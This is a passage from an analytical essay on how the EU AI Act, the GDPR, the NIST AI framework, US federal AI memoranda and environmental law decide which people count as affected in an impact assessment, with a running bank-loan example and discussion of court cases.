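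Someone in the employee's position has one other route, Article 85, which lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act. But he would need to suspect a breach, and he could lose his job just as easily because of a lawful refusal.

### What Parliament wanted in 2023

The European Commission's original proposal contained no fundamental rights impact assessment. Parliament added one in June 2023, according to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*. Parliament's published amendments would also have defined an affected person as any individual or group "subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system". That definition would clearly have included the baker's employee, but it would not have entitled him to an explanation, because Parliament limited that right to people subject to a decision, as the final Act does.

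He would have gained more from Parliament's version of the assessment itself. It applied to all deployers of Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure, so the supermarket would have had to assess its hiring software. It would have had to describe the reasonably foreseeable impact on fundamental rights and, separately, the specific risks to marginalised people and vulnerable groups. Neither requirement depended on the list of categories.

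Suppose a city council forgot to list homeless people when it assessed a housing tool. Under Parliament's text, the council would have had a second chance to think of them when it answered the question about marginalised people. In the final Act, the only question about risks covers just the people already listed. The change removed a safeguard against omissions and an explicit reference to the people assessors most often forget. The safeguard would have worked less well for someone like the baker's employee, who need not be marginalised and whom the decision harms only because he works for her.

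Parliament's text also required deployers, except small and medium-sized businesses, to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, as far as possible, and to allow six weeks for responses. The representatives it named included equality bodies, consumer agencies, trade unions and employers' organisations. Under Recital 96 of the final Act, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. This creates no duty, because the wording is optional and recitals only help courts interpret a law.

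The softer version has some merit, because Article 27 applies to small public bodies as well as ministries, and six weeks of consultation is a lot for a village school with one piece of software. But Parliament's list of organisations could have helped identify affected groups that the deployer had missed. A deployer that follows recital 96 will invite representatives of the groups it has already thought of. A trade union with a standing place in the process could have raised the risk to borrowers' employees even if the bank had never considered them.

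Parliament's text would also have required public authorities and certain companies to publish a summary of the results, with any data protection impact assessment attached. Under the final Act, public authorities must register a summary in an EU database, although entries on policing, migration and border control are not public. Banks and insurers do not have to publish anything, so if a bank leaves the baker's employee off its list, he will probably never find out.

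### The data protection assessment and the data subject

Many people whom Article 27 does not cover will appear in a data protection impact assessment instead. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations, including private companies, to carry out this assessment when their use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The supermarket would normally have to do one for its hiring software, because the rule is meant to cover processing such as ranking applicants by computer.

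Under the GDPR, a high risk to any natural person can trigger the duty to carry out an assessment, but the organisation need only assess the risks to data subjects, the identifiable people to whom the data relate. Canada's directive similarly narrows its coverage from anyone's rights to those of clients.

A person can be a data subject without being a decision subject, as a grandparent would be if their records fed into a child's risk score, as in Allegheny County. If the baker's husband guaranteed her loan, he would also count as a data subject, because the bank would hold data about him. Her employee would count only if the bank held something like a payroll record that identified the employee. Whether linked third parties are included therefore depends on what data is held about them, which has little to do with how badly a decision could hurt them.

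The GDPR has a stronger consultation requirement than the AI Act. An organisation must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". That qualifier leaves considerable room to avoid consulting, and the organisation can also protect commercial interests and security. The duty is still binding, though it covers a narrower group than recital 96 of the AI Act, which only suggests consultation.

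The European Union's 2026 amendments link the fundamental rights impact assessment more closely to the data protection impact assessment. Originally, the first had to "complement" the second. Now, where the data protection assessment already meets an obligation in Article 27, the deployer may refer to it or copy the relevant part. This is sensible for a description of how an office uses its software, which would be the same in both assessments.

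Under point (c), a deployer strictly can't rely on a list of data subjects alone, because it doesn't fully answer who is affected. But an official with both forms open may well copy the list across, and the assessment would then omit everyone without a record in the system. A separate question about people whose data the system does not use would reduce that risk and add very little work.

### The timetable and the draft template

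Deployers were originally due to start these assessments on 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

If a system is on the market before the new date, the Act's duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Under EU rules, a system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model is. A bank could therefore buy a copy of an older scoring system in 2029 and, on a natural reading, use it without any assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

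Article 86 formally began to apply in August 2026 because it lies outside the chapters and sections that the amendments postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A court may have to decide whether anyone can claim an explanation before then.

The questionnaire that deployers will fill in is still a draft. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps implement the Act, published it on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). An explanatory notice covers matters such as which deployers must do an assessment and when. Deployers will have to use the final questionnaire,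 and an online version should make it easier to complete.

In a statement on the assessments, the European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), had asked for this kind of consultation, calling for meaningful public involvement in developing the template. It also wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or to get help from someone who does. That expertise could help with point (c), where the main difficulty is thinking of people the assessor doesn't deal with directly.

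The draft follows the structure of Article 27, which lists the affected people before the risks. The template can still add prompts that the article lacks, such as prompts about members of an applicant's household or people who work for the applicant. The AI Office is recruiting deployers to try the draft on their own systems and aims for a balance of sectors, sizes and countries. The trial should show which questions confuse deployers, but it is less likely to show which groups they left out, because they cannot report missing a group they never considered.

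### Early models and tools

The duty has not yet begun, so no deployer has had to notify an authority of an assessment under Article 27. The early evidence consists of guides, templates and trial cases, which show more about what their designers consider important than about what deployers do.

In October 2026, Catalonia's data protection authority released a free desktop tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Organising an assessment by right can help assessors notice affected people who are not applicants. For example, an assessor of a lending system who works through the EU's charter will reach the rights of the child, and may then think of applicants' children. But a single rating for each right can hide that one group bears most of the harm, so deployers would do well to rate each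 right separately for each category of people.

DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan template for carrying out both assessments together, focuses more on data subjects. It opens with the personal data an organisation will process. It has a heading on risks to people in general, but its consultation heading is "Opinion of data subjects" and appears in the data protection part. An organisation that consulted only under that heading would hear from the baker, and perhaps her husband, but not from her employee.

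Banks are also preparing. Staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo worked with university researchers on a method that combines a questionnaire with a matrix, and tried it on a test case called LoanLens (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*). A method that a bank has helped design is more likely to suit how banks work. But it also lets an organisation that will have to account for its conduct help write the questions, which worried Metcalf and colleagues. Because nobody's loan depends on the test case, it cannot show which of these effects matters more.

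Other guidance goes beyond the legal minimum on participation. *Proposing PaFRIA* turns the suggestion in recital 96 into a participatory process for deployers. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero's advice for EU-funded researchers also has a section on participation, but it is not official guidance and creates no obligations (Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*). *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written for public authorities by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases and draws on international human rights standards.

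Public authorities will face some of the hardest cases. In its report on high-risk AI, FRA (2025) singled out decisions about public benefits and asylum as areas where AI can profoundly affect fundamental rights. One person usually makes the application, but a whole household may depend on the result, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. An authority that lists only "claimants" under point (c) names only the people it already deals with. If the claimants' children are also likely to be affected, leaving them out breaches the article, but none of the article's later elements would reveal the omission.

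## NIST guidance: anyone affected directly or indirectly

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, covers more people than the Canadian or EU rules on AI. It plainly includes the baker's employee. The EU's Article 27 probably does too, but Canada's questionnaire never prompts anyone to consider that employee. However, an organisation that uses the NIST framework can decide how far to trace a system's effects and whom to consult.

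### The definition

NIST's *Appendix A* describes the people involved in an AI system's lifecycle. It defines "affected individuals/communities" as all individuals, groups, communities or organisations "directly or indirectly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. NIST adds that they "do not necessarily interact" with the system.

The word "indirectly" includes people like the baker's employee, who are affected through a further event, decision or person. The sentence about interaction includes people who never apply for anything, log in or supply data. A person can fit one description without fitting the other. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car is harmed directly without ever having used it. A teacher who uses a marking tool every day might be harmed only indirectly, if wrong marks hurt the school's reputation and then her career.

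The definition is also broader than the EU's in other ways. It includes organisations, so the baker's flour wholesaler itself counts, as well as its owners. An effect doesn't have to be likely, and it doesn't have to come from the system's use, so the definition could include the workers who labelled the training data.

NIST has a separate entry for end users, who use a system for a particular purpose and may be experts or complete beginners. In the bank, the end user is the loan officer who reads the score. The baker is an affected individual, although in Canadian terms she would be the client. A person can be both an end user and an affected individual, for example when someone asks a public chatbot for medical advice and follows it.

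A third entry covers the general public and is harder to tell apart from the second. NIST describes the public as the group "most likely to directly experience" the benefits and harms of AI, which seems to make its members affected individuals as well. The distinction still matters when an organisation chooses whom to ask. Loan officers can explain whether the software is easy to use, and an open call for comments will reach people who follow banking policy, but consulting these groups is not a reliable way to hear from the employees of small borrowers.

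The framework defines affected people broadly but gives them a limited role. In NIST's *Audience* (2023), the main audience is the people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and manage AI systems. People whom a system might affect belong to a separate audience that "informs the primary audience". They can help explain a system's effects and propose limits on its operation, but the framework gives them no way to enforce those limits.

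### From the definition to the Map function

The framework groups its recommendations into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Map is the closest to scoping, because an organisation uses it to work out what a system is for, where it will operate and how it might affect people. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the results an organisation should aim for, and the *Map* chapter of its online playbook suggests how to achieve them. Three of these results matter most for deciding who counts as affected.

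Under Map 1.1, the organisation documents the system's purpose and setting, including possible effects on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet. The playbook adds "impacted individuals, groups, and communities" to this list, and recommends tracking effects even after the organisation retires the system. In its one worked example of a downstream effect, a change to a model alters the number of candidates who get a job interview. Those candidates are decision subjects, only one step from the software, so the example offers little help with identifying people further away.

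Map 5.1 covers the likelihood and size of "each identified impact", and the playbook suggests asking "Which population(s) does the AI system impact?" An organisation that answers carelessly will rate only the effects it has already noticed, much like a deployer following Article 27. NIST does recommend evidence that could correct the answer, such as public incident reports, experience with similar systems and feedback from outside the development team. A bank might learn about the employees by reading about another lender's refusals.

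Map 5.2 concerns regular engagement with "relevant AI actors", including feedback about unanticipated effects. It is unclear whether this phrase covers the baker's employee. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) adopts a definition of AI actors as those who "play an active role" in a system's lifecycle, which he does not, but Appendix A lists affected individuals under "Additional AI actors". The playbook favours including him, since it recommends engaging stakeholders at the earliest stage to find effects on individuals, groups and society.

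The most useful advice on indirect effects is under Map 3.2. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, compiled the playbook's suggested actions as they stood in 2023. His *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (2023) records NIST's suggestion that, when harms are "not direct or obvious", organisations can work with outsiders and potentially affected communities to establish who could be harmed, how and when. This at least prompts an assessor to look beyond the applicant.

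NIST published a companion profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, on 26 July 2024, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. One of the profile's suggested actions is to identify the classes of people, groups or ecosystems that a system might affect by engaging directly with potentially affected communities. The action comes under fairness and bias in the measure function. It is a good idea, because people often know about consequences that a development team would never guess. But the team has to choose which communities to approach before it can learn from them, so the action is better at extending a list than at starting one. (How assessors can draw up a first list is a separate matter.)

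The framework and the playbook are both voluntary, and organisations can apply the whole framework or only the parts that suit their needs and resources. Measure 1.3 recommends consulting affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which NIST defines as the risk an organisation is willing to accept while pursuing its mission. A bank could therefore follow the framework in good faith, decide for itself that wrongful refusals are within its tolerance, and consult none of the people affected, including those who would lose their jobs.

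### Where indirect effects stop

If the bank takes the definition literally, the baker's employee counts as affected, and so do his children, the landlord of the empty shop and the café that bought her bread. The rival bakery that gains her customers counts too, since an effect can be good. If each affected person affects ten others in turn, one refusal reaches a thousand people at the third step and a million at the sixth, ignoring overlaps.

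Political philosophers have a similar problem with voting. The all-affected principle gives everyone whose interests a decision affects a say in making it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that this principle, applied consistently, gives almost everyone a vote on almost everything. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A group of voters can't settle its own membership by voting, because somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote. It needs some other principle.
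2. The usual tests are territory, nationality and shared history. These make sense mainly because people who have them in common tend to affect one another's interests, so the underlying principle is to include everyone whose interests a decision affects.
3. Whom a decision affects depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. If the principle covers only people whom the decision actually affects, it can't identify the voters in advance.
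4. It must therefore cover everyone whom the decision might affect, whichever option wins.
5. The options depend on who sets the agenda, so the principle must also cover everyone whom any possible option on any possible agenda might affect.
6. For almost anyone, there is some possible option that would affect them. So almost everyone should have a vote on almost everything.

The third step is the least familiar. A town might vote on a dam that would dry out the farms downstream. If the town rejects the dam, the farmers carry on as before, and on a strict reading the decision hasn't affected them. On that reading, they had a right to vote only if the town approves the dam, which nobody could know until after the vote.

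Goodin kept the principle despite this conclusion. He thought a very wide franchise was right in theory but impractical, so he looked at second-best arrangements, such as limiting what a group can do to outsiders or making it compensate them. The playbook faintly resembles the first of these. According to Fergusson, it suggested that organisations consider narrowing the settings in which they deploy a system, taking account of direct and indirect effects.

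Much of Goodin's argument applies to impact assessment, but the fifth step mostly doesn't. An assessor usually has a definite proposal and a few alternatives, such as the smaller drilling plan in Wyoming, and doesn't need to consider every system the bank could conceivably buy. The word "indirectly" still extends the affected group from the baker to the café and beyond, and would do so even if the bank's agenda had only one option.

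The third step matters because organisations often assess a system before they have settled how to use it. Suppose the bank is choosing between refusing everyone who scores below 600 and refusing everyone below 550. The choice matters most to applicants who score between 550 and 600, but if the bank settles on 550 before listing the people it might refuse, the assessment will leave them out. It would do better to list the people affected under each option it is seriously considering. The playbook's advice to consider alternatives that don't use AI supports this, since some applicants might do better, or worse, without a score.

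Adding a group to an assessment adds about a paragraph to the document, whereas adding a voter to an election dilutes everyone else's vote. Including everyone might therefore be acceptable in a first list of affected people, even if it seems absurd for elections. But the bank still has to decide whose losses to investigate and whom to interview, and a list of everyone doesn't help it choose.

### Including only the people subject to a decision

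The main alternative to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people whom a decision binds. The philosopher Nancy Fraser defended a version of it in *Scales of Justice* (2008), partly because the all-affected principle seemed to include everyone whom a decision might affect, however remotely. The all-subjected principle has a natural limit because a law binds a definite set of people.

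Its supporters can also argue that being affected by a decision is the wrong kind of reason for having a say in it. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband matters enormously to all four, but none of them should get a vote. That seems right, and it shows that a large stake in someone else's decision isn't enough to earn control over it. It doesn't show that she should ignore the suitors' feelings. An organisation can likewise describe a harm, or ask about it, without giving anyone control over its decision.

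The all-subjected principle leaves out people who aren't bound by a decision but can still suffer badly from it. A factory's permit, for example, places no duty on the family living downwind. The principle may also cover more people than it appears to, since states apply some of their laws to people abroad. Goodin argued in 2016 that this could make it nearly as expansive as the all-affected principle.

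AI rules use a looser version of this idea. A bank's refusal doesn't command the baker to do anything, as a law commands a citizen, but she is subject to it in the sense that the decision is about her. Canada's definition of a client and the EU's right to an explanation both work this way. This is a sensible limit on who gets an explanation, but using it to limit whose harms are examined leaves out the employee merely because his name wasn't on the form.

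### Thresholds and influence in proportion to stakes

Some defenders of the all-affected principle have tried to limit it by counting only serious effects. The philosopher Carol Gould, for example, proposes giving outsiders a say when a decision affects their basic human rights. Her standard would include someone who loses a home but not someone who has to find a new place to buy bread.

A severity threshold can miss large harms that are spread across many people. If a refusal costs the baker $20,000, ten other people $2,000 each and a hundred more $200 each, a threshold of $1,000 excludes the hundred, although together they lose as much as she does. An assessor could partly correct for this by applying a second threshold to each group's total loss.

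A probability threshold counts only people whom the decision is reasonably likely to affect. Goodin objected that the probabilities depend on who makes the decision. This is less serious for an assessor, because the bank can estimate the chance of harm separately under each cut-off score. The bigger concern, as with the word "likely" in the EU's Article 27, is that a threshold could exclude people who face a small chance of catastrophic harm. A sensible rule would set a lower threshold for losing one's liberty than for losing a week's wages.

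Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argued that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. This avoids a sharp cut-off, because even people with a tiny stake get a little say. In an assessment, this might mean long interviews with people who could lose their livelihoods and a comment form for everyone else. Somebody still has to measure the stakes, and if the bank does this, it has an interest in finding them small.

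NIST doesn't set a threshold for how likely or how large an effect must be to count. An organisation that follows Map 5.1 records both for each effect, and the playbook suggests a scale such as red, amber and green. NIST doesn't specify which colours require action, so two banks could find the same risk to employees and reasonably reach opposite conclusions about whether to include them.

NIST also doesn't give more influence to people with more at stake. It accepts that engagement with outsiders may vary with the system's risk level, the make-up of the internal team and the organisation's policies. The risk level is related to what people stand to lose, but it describes the system as a whole, so if a system is low-risk for most people and ruinous for a few, those few get no extra attention.

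The NIST framework needs some flexibility because it is meant for organisations as different as hospitals, banks and video game makers. Environmental law, which has had to set limits on indirect effects for much longer, is more specific about how far an assessor must trace them. An organisation using the framework could publish its own thresholds for who counts as affected before it lists those people, so that outsiders can see whom it excluded and why.

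### The revision of the framework

The 2023 text may soon change. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes in its current online copy. NIST says it is revising the text and will update the playbook afterwards. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

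A change in official wording may also confuse readers looking for the framework. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the Trump administration has replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in much official language, though the State Department's instructions to its staff preserve legal terms. The framework has kept its name on NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026.

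The definition of affected individuals mentions none of the three subjects, so NIST could leave it unchanged. The passages about who does the assessing are more likely to be cut. NIST lists experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility among the people who help design a system, and under Map 1.2 the team's skills should "reflect demographic diversity". If NIST deletes these passages, organisations will have the same broad definition but less encouragement to include colleagues who might notice that an affected group has been left out.

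### What federal agencies must do

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for the executive branch, requires US federal agencies to assess some of their AI systems. The current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). On 3 April 2025 it replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

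The duties in both memoranda apply to AI that serves as a principal basis for important decisions. The comparison below covers "rights-impacting" AI under the 2024 memorandum and "high-impact" AI under the 2025 one.

| Subject | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Agencies must consult affected communities and seek public feedback where appropriate | Agencies must give end users and the public a way to submit feedback where appropriate |
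| People in the impact assessment | Agencies should document the stakeholders the system will affect most | Agencies must document potential effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
| Notice | Agencies must notify people of adverse decisions that specifically concern them | No equivalent among the minimum practices |
| Appeal | Agencies must offer human review and a possible remedy where practicable | Agencies must offer human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate |
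| Opting out | Agencies must offer a human alternative where practicable | Only in pilot programmes, when possible |

NIST's three groups help show what changed in the first row. The 2024 duty concerned affected communities, while the 2025 duty concerns end users and the public and leaves out the group in between. An agency previously had to seek out the people its system might hurt, but it can now open a feedback form and wait for them to respond. The 2025 memorandum still lists hearings, usability tests and processes for hearing from "affected groups", but OMB only recommends them. The list also omits outreach to federal employee groups and unions, which the 2024 list included.

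Under the older duty, agencies didn't have to consult the target of a fraud investigation, although they were supposed to consider asking civil society groups or other experts instead. OMB's examples of affected communities were customers, meaning people and organisations that deal with an agency, and federal employees. An agency could have consulted only its customers and felt it had complied. The example for the impact assessment was broader. For AI that controls a water treatment plant, the stakeholders might include local residents, who never use the software.

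It's hard to know how much good the consultation duty did, because agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply and OMB withdrew the memorandum about four months later. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* rightly emphasises the safeguards that survived, including testing before deployment, documented impact assessments, monitoring and human intervention. The 2025 memorandum also requires a reviewer from inside the agency, but outside the development team, to look for gaps in each assessment, and that reviewer could point out a missing group. But if the aim is to find people the agency doesn't already know about, the loss of the consultation duty matters more than any of the safeguards Brookings lists.

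The new wording is broader in one respect. Under the 2024 memorandum, AI was rights-impacting only if the decision concerned a specific individual or entity and significantly affected that same individual or entity. The 2025 definition of high-impact AI refers to significant effects on "an individual or entity's" rights or access to things like housing, credit and employment, without requiring the decision to be about that individual or entity. If a federal agency used AI to refuse the baker a small-business loan, the effect on her employee's job could arguably help make the system high-impact. The agency would then have to assess the system, but it still wouldn't have to consult the employee.

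The requirement that AI be a "principal basis" for a decision can remove the duty to assess its impacts. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for pre-employment screening, but accepts that a system can contribute to hiring without being a principal basis for the result. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, took the view that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency that agrees can introduce such a tool without the impact assessment in OMB's memorandum, so it need not consider the applicants the tool might wrongly reject, or their families.

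## Environmental law: how far a project's effects reach

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) does not define an affected person or list the people agencies must consider. A federal agency predicts the physical changes that would result from what it plans to do or approve, traces where they lead, and describes the people it finds there. These could be anyone, including people who have never dealt with the agency. But the agency has to stop tracing effects somewhere, and each time the courts have let an agency stop, some people have been left out of the assessment.

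### From a project to the people around it

NEPA applies to major federal actions, including permits for private projects, that significantly affect the quality of the human environment. The Act controls only the review process, so an agency that has properly described a harm may still approve the project.

Suppose a company needs a federal permit for a quarry. The agency would go through roughly four steps:

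1. It defines the action, in this case digging stone at one site and taking it away by lorry for 20 years.
2. It traces the effects. As amended in 2023, NEPA covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, which federal regulations explained as those likely enough that a person of ordinary prudence would take them into account. Here they might be noise, dust, silt in the river and heavier traffic.
3. It draws the affected area, which differs for each effect. The noise might carry for a mile, the dust for five miles downwind, and the silt as far as the next town downstream.
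4. It describes who lives in each area, using census figures, maps of schools and hospitals, and fieldwork.

A household can be inside the area assessed for dust but outside the area assessed for noise, so the agency counts people separately for each harm. The quarry company is the applicant (the "client" in Canadian terms), but most of the assessment is about other people.

The census figures used in the last step cover residents, so they miss people who fish in the river but live elsewhere. They can also undercount seasonal workers. The agency will find these people only if it also studies how people use the area.

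### Fear of an accident

In March 1979 an accident damaged one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The other reactor was already shut for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered its owner to keep it closed. When the Commission later considered a restart, a residents' group called People Against Nuclear Energy argued that reopening it would itself make people ill. The group described anxiety, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers, and predicted that doctors, teachers and businesses would avoid the area. The Commission refused to take evidence on these claims.

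The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that refusal in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). It accepted that NEPA can cover psychological health, but held that an effect counts only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. The Commission had studied the low-level radiation, fog and warm water that restarting the reactor would release, as well as what might happen in an accident. But the Court did not consider the risk of an accident a physical change, and it attributed the residents' distress to their perception of that risk.

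Residents therefore counted as affected because they might be exposed to radiation, but not because they were too frightened to sleep, however severe the harm. The ruling also excluded their relatives in other parts of the country, who might worry just as much.

The Supreme Court gave practical reasons for the limit. Agencies would need psychiatric expertise that they had no other use for, and they would struggle to distinguish illness caused by a risk from distress about a policy someone disliked. These are good reasons not to make a nuclear regulator investigate the harm, but they don't show that it is imaginary, and the justices said they weren't suggesting it was. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, contrasted this distress with psychological injury from the direct sensory impact of a physical change. By that distinction, someone psychologically harmed by the noise of the quarry's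 blasting would have a stronger claim than someone who fears a meltdown.

### Effects an agency cannot prevent

For about two decades, the United States kept most Mexican lorries from travelling beyond a zone near the border. President George W. Bush decided to lift the ban, but Congress barred the federal lorry-safety agency from processing applications until it had issued new safety rules. The agency's environmental assessment covered the effects of the rules, such as fumes and noise from extra roadside inspections. The agency left out pollution from the additional Mexican lorries because it attributed that pollution to the end of the ban.

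The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this approach in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004). The Court pointed out that the agency could not overrule the president, exclude Mexican carriers as a class or regulate their exhaust. Because the agency had no power to prevent the pollution, the law did not treat it as the cause. The assessment therefore covered families living beside inspection sites but not those beside busy motorways, even if the lorries did more harm to the families beside the motorways.

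This makes some sense, because if an agency must issue a rule whatever it learns about exhaust fumes, studying them won't change its decision. But an assessment also tells the public who will be harmed, and the motorway family could have used that information to lobby Congress. The president's decision didn't require an assessment either, because NEPA applies to federal agencies and the president is not one.

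### The wells and refineries at either end of a railway

The most important recent limit arose from a dispute over a planned 88-mile railway in Utah. A group of seven counties and a railway company wanted to connect the Uinta Basin to the national rail network so that more of its waxy crude oil could reach refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, published an environmental impact statement in 2021 and approved the line. Eagle County in neighbouring Colorado and several environmental groups sued. A federal appeals court found that the Board should have analysed the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The court reasoned that the railway's undisputed purpose was to increase oil production and that the Board could have refused permission.

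The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* on 29 May 2025. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that an agency need not study other projects that are separate in time or place, or projects that lie outside its authority and that somebody else would have to start. The Board had to consider building and running the railway, so people living beside the track counted, but it could leave out people living near new wells in the basin or near the refineries.

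Distance from a project does not by itself exclude anyone. Legal Planet (2025), an environmental law blog, distinguishes effects that reach people without further action by others from effects of a separate project. Soil that washes into a river and kills fish many miles away can count, as can fumes that drift downwind. Effects on a refinery's neighbours belong to the second group because another company has to refine the oil first.

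Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) accepts that the proposed action is a sensible starting point, since NEPA requires agencies to review it. The opinion's next step, that a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation", is weaker. A proximate cause is one close enough to a harm to matter legally. Someone else's decision can make a harm harder to predict, but that wasn't much of a problem here, because the railway's purpose was to carry oil to refineries.

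The decision also affects who decides how far a review extends. Courts still decide whether an agency has legal authority over another project. But whether two projects are separate in time or place is mainly a question of fact, and judges must now defer heavily to the agency's answer. An agency may study more than the law requires, but a group it leaves out will find it hard to get a court to intervene.

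Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds, closer to *Public Citizen*. In her view, the Board had no authority to reject the railway because of harm from the products it would carry, so it had no duty to study that harm. Her reasoning would include more people in the assessment than the majority's when an agency has the power to refuse a project because of such effects.

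All eight justices relied partly on the idea that other authorities would review the wells and refineries. Kranz and Perls doubt that this will protect people exposed to several sources of pollution, because most federal environmental laws regulate one source and one pollutant at a time. Suppose illness becomes common above 12 units of a pollutant, and five plants each add 3 units to the same neighbourhood. Each plant's assessor can accurately report that the plant adds only 3 units, but residents breathe 15. The EU's Article 27 has the same gap, since five banks can each report a single refusal.

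Agencies began to use the ruling almost immediately. In June 2025 the Interior Department approved the expansion of the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana, whose coal was to go to Japan and South Korea. The department said it did not have to analyse the effects of burning the coal, because it did not control the burning and the effects were too remote. But it left its existing analysis of some of those effects in its environmental review.

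### A different answer in Surrey

Less than a year before *Seven County*, the UK Supreme Court had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about oil. Surrey County Council had given a developer permission to produce oil at Horse Hill, near Gatwick Airport. The developer's environmental statement counted the greenhouse gases released at the site, about 140,000 tonnes over the project's life, but not the more than ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide that burning the oil would release. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the permission.

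In June 2024 the court ruled for her by three votes to two. UK regulations based on an EU directive require developers to assess a project's likely significant effects, both direct and indirect. Everyone in the case agreed that the oil would inevitably be refined and burned. The majority therefore held that the emissions from burning it, wherever that happened, were effects of extracting it, and that refining it first did not change this. They contrasted oil with steel, which can go into so many products that nobody could sensibly estimate the emissions from all of them.

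The two courts also disagreed about how much to leave to the authority that approves a project. In *Seven County* the judges deferred to the Board on how far to trace the project's effects. In *Finch* the majority treated whether the emissions were effects of the project as a question of law, with only one right answer on the agreed facts. They worried that otherwise two councils could reach opposite conclusions about identical projects. The dissenting judges thought that emissions from burning oil were a matter for national policy and poorly suited to a local planning decision. Their view resembles the American argument that somebody else will deal with them.

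The court in *Finch* did not have to decide how probable a later step must be before its effects count, because it was certain that the oil would be burned. The ruling also doesn't help much with identifying people. Carbon dioxide from Surrey's oil adds to warming everywhere, so a developer can comply by reporting the tonnes emitted without naming anyone who will suffer from floods or heat. Metcalf and colleagues describe this difference between impact and harm, and here it grows as the assessor follows the effects further.

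### Minority and low-income populations

An agency can include everyone in the affected area and still overlook the people who are worst affected. If a freight depot in a town of 10,000 people adds 20 units of pollution for the 500 who live next to it and none for anyone else, the average increase is one unit. A reader who saw only the average would think the depot was fairly harmless.

Environmental justice reviews were meant to prevent this. In 1994, President Clinton's Executive Order 12898 directed federal agencies to identify and address disproportionately high and adverse effects of their actions on minority and low-income populations. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversees NEPA, explained in 1997 how to find them.

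An agency was to identify a minority population if minorities made up more than half of the people in the affected area, or if their share was "meaningfully greater" than in a suitable comparison area, such as the surrounding county. The council set no figure for this, but staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a difference of 20 percentage points. Under that rule, a neighbourhood with a 35% minority population in a county with 12% would qualify. For low-income populations, agencies used the Census Bureau's poverty thresholds.

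The agency then compared the harm to these populations with the harm to everyone else. The result could depend heavily on the area chosen, since a small community might not stand out in a large one. The 1997 guidance warned against choosing an area that obscured a community in this way. It also allowed an agency to treat scattered people, such as migrant workers, as one population if they had the same exposure.

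In these reviews, agencies gave separate consideration to some of the people they already counted as affected, but did not change who counted. The European Parliament's 2023 text would similarly have made deployers consider marginalised people separately. Poor families near a distant refinery gained nothing from such a review if the agency had already decided that refining was a separate project.

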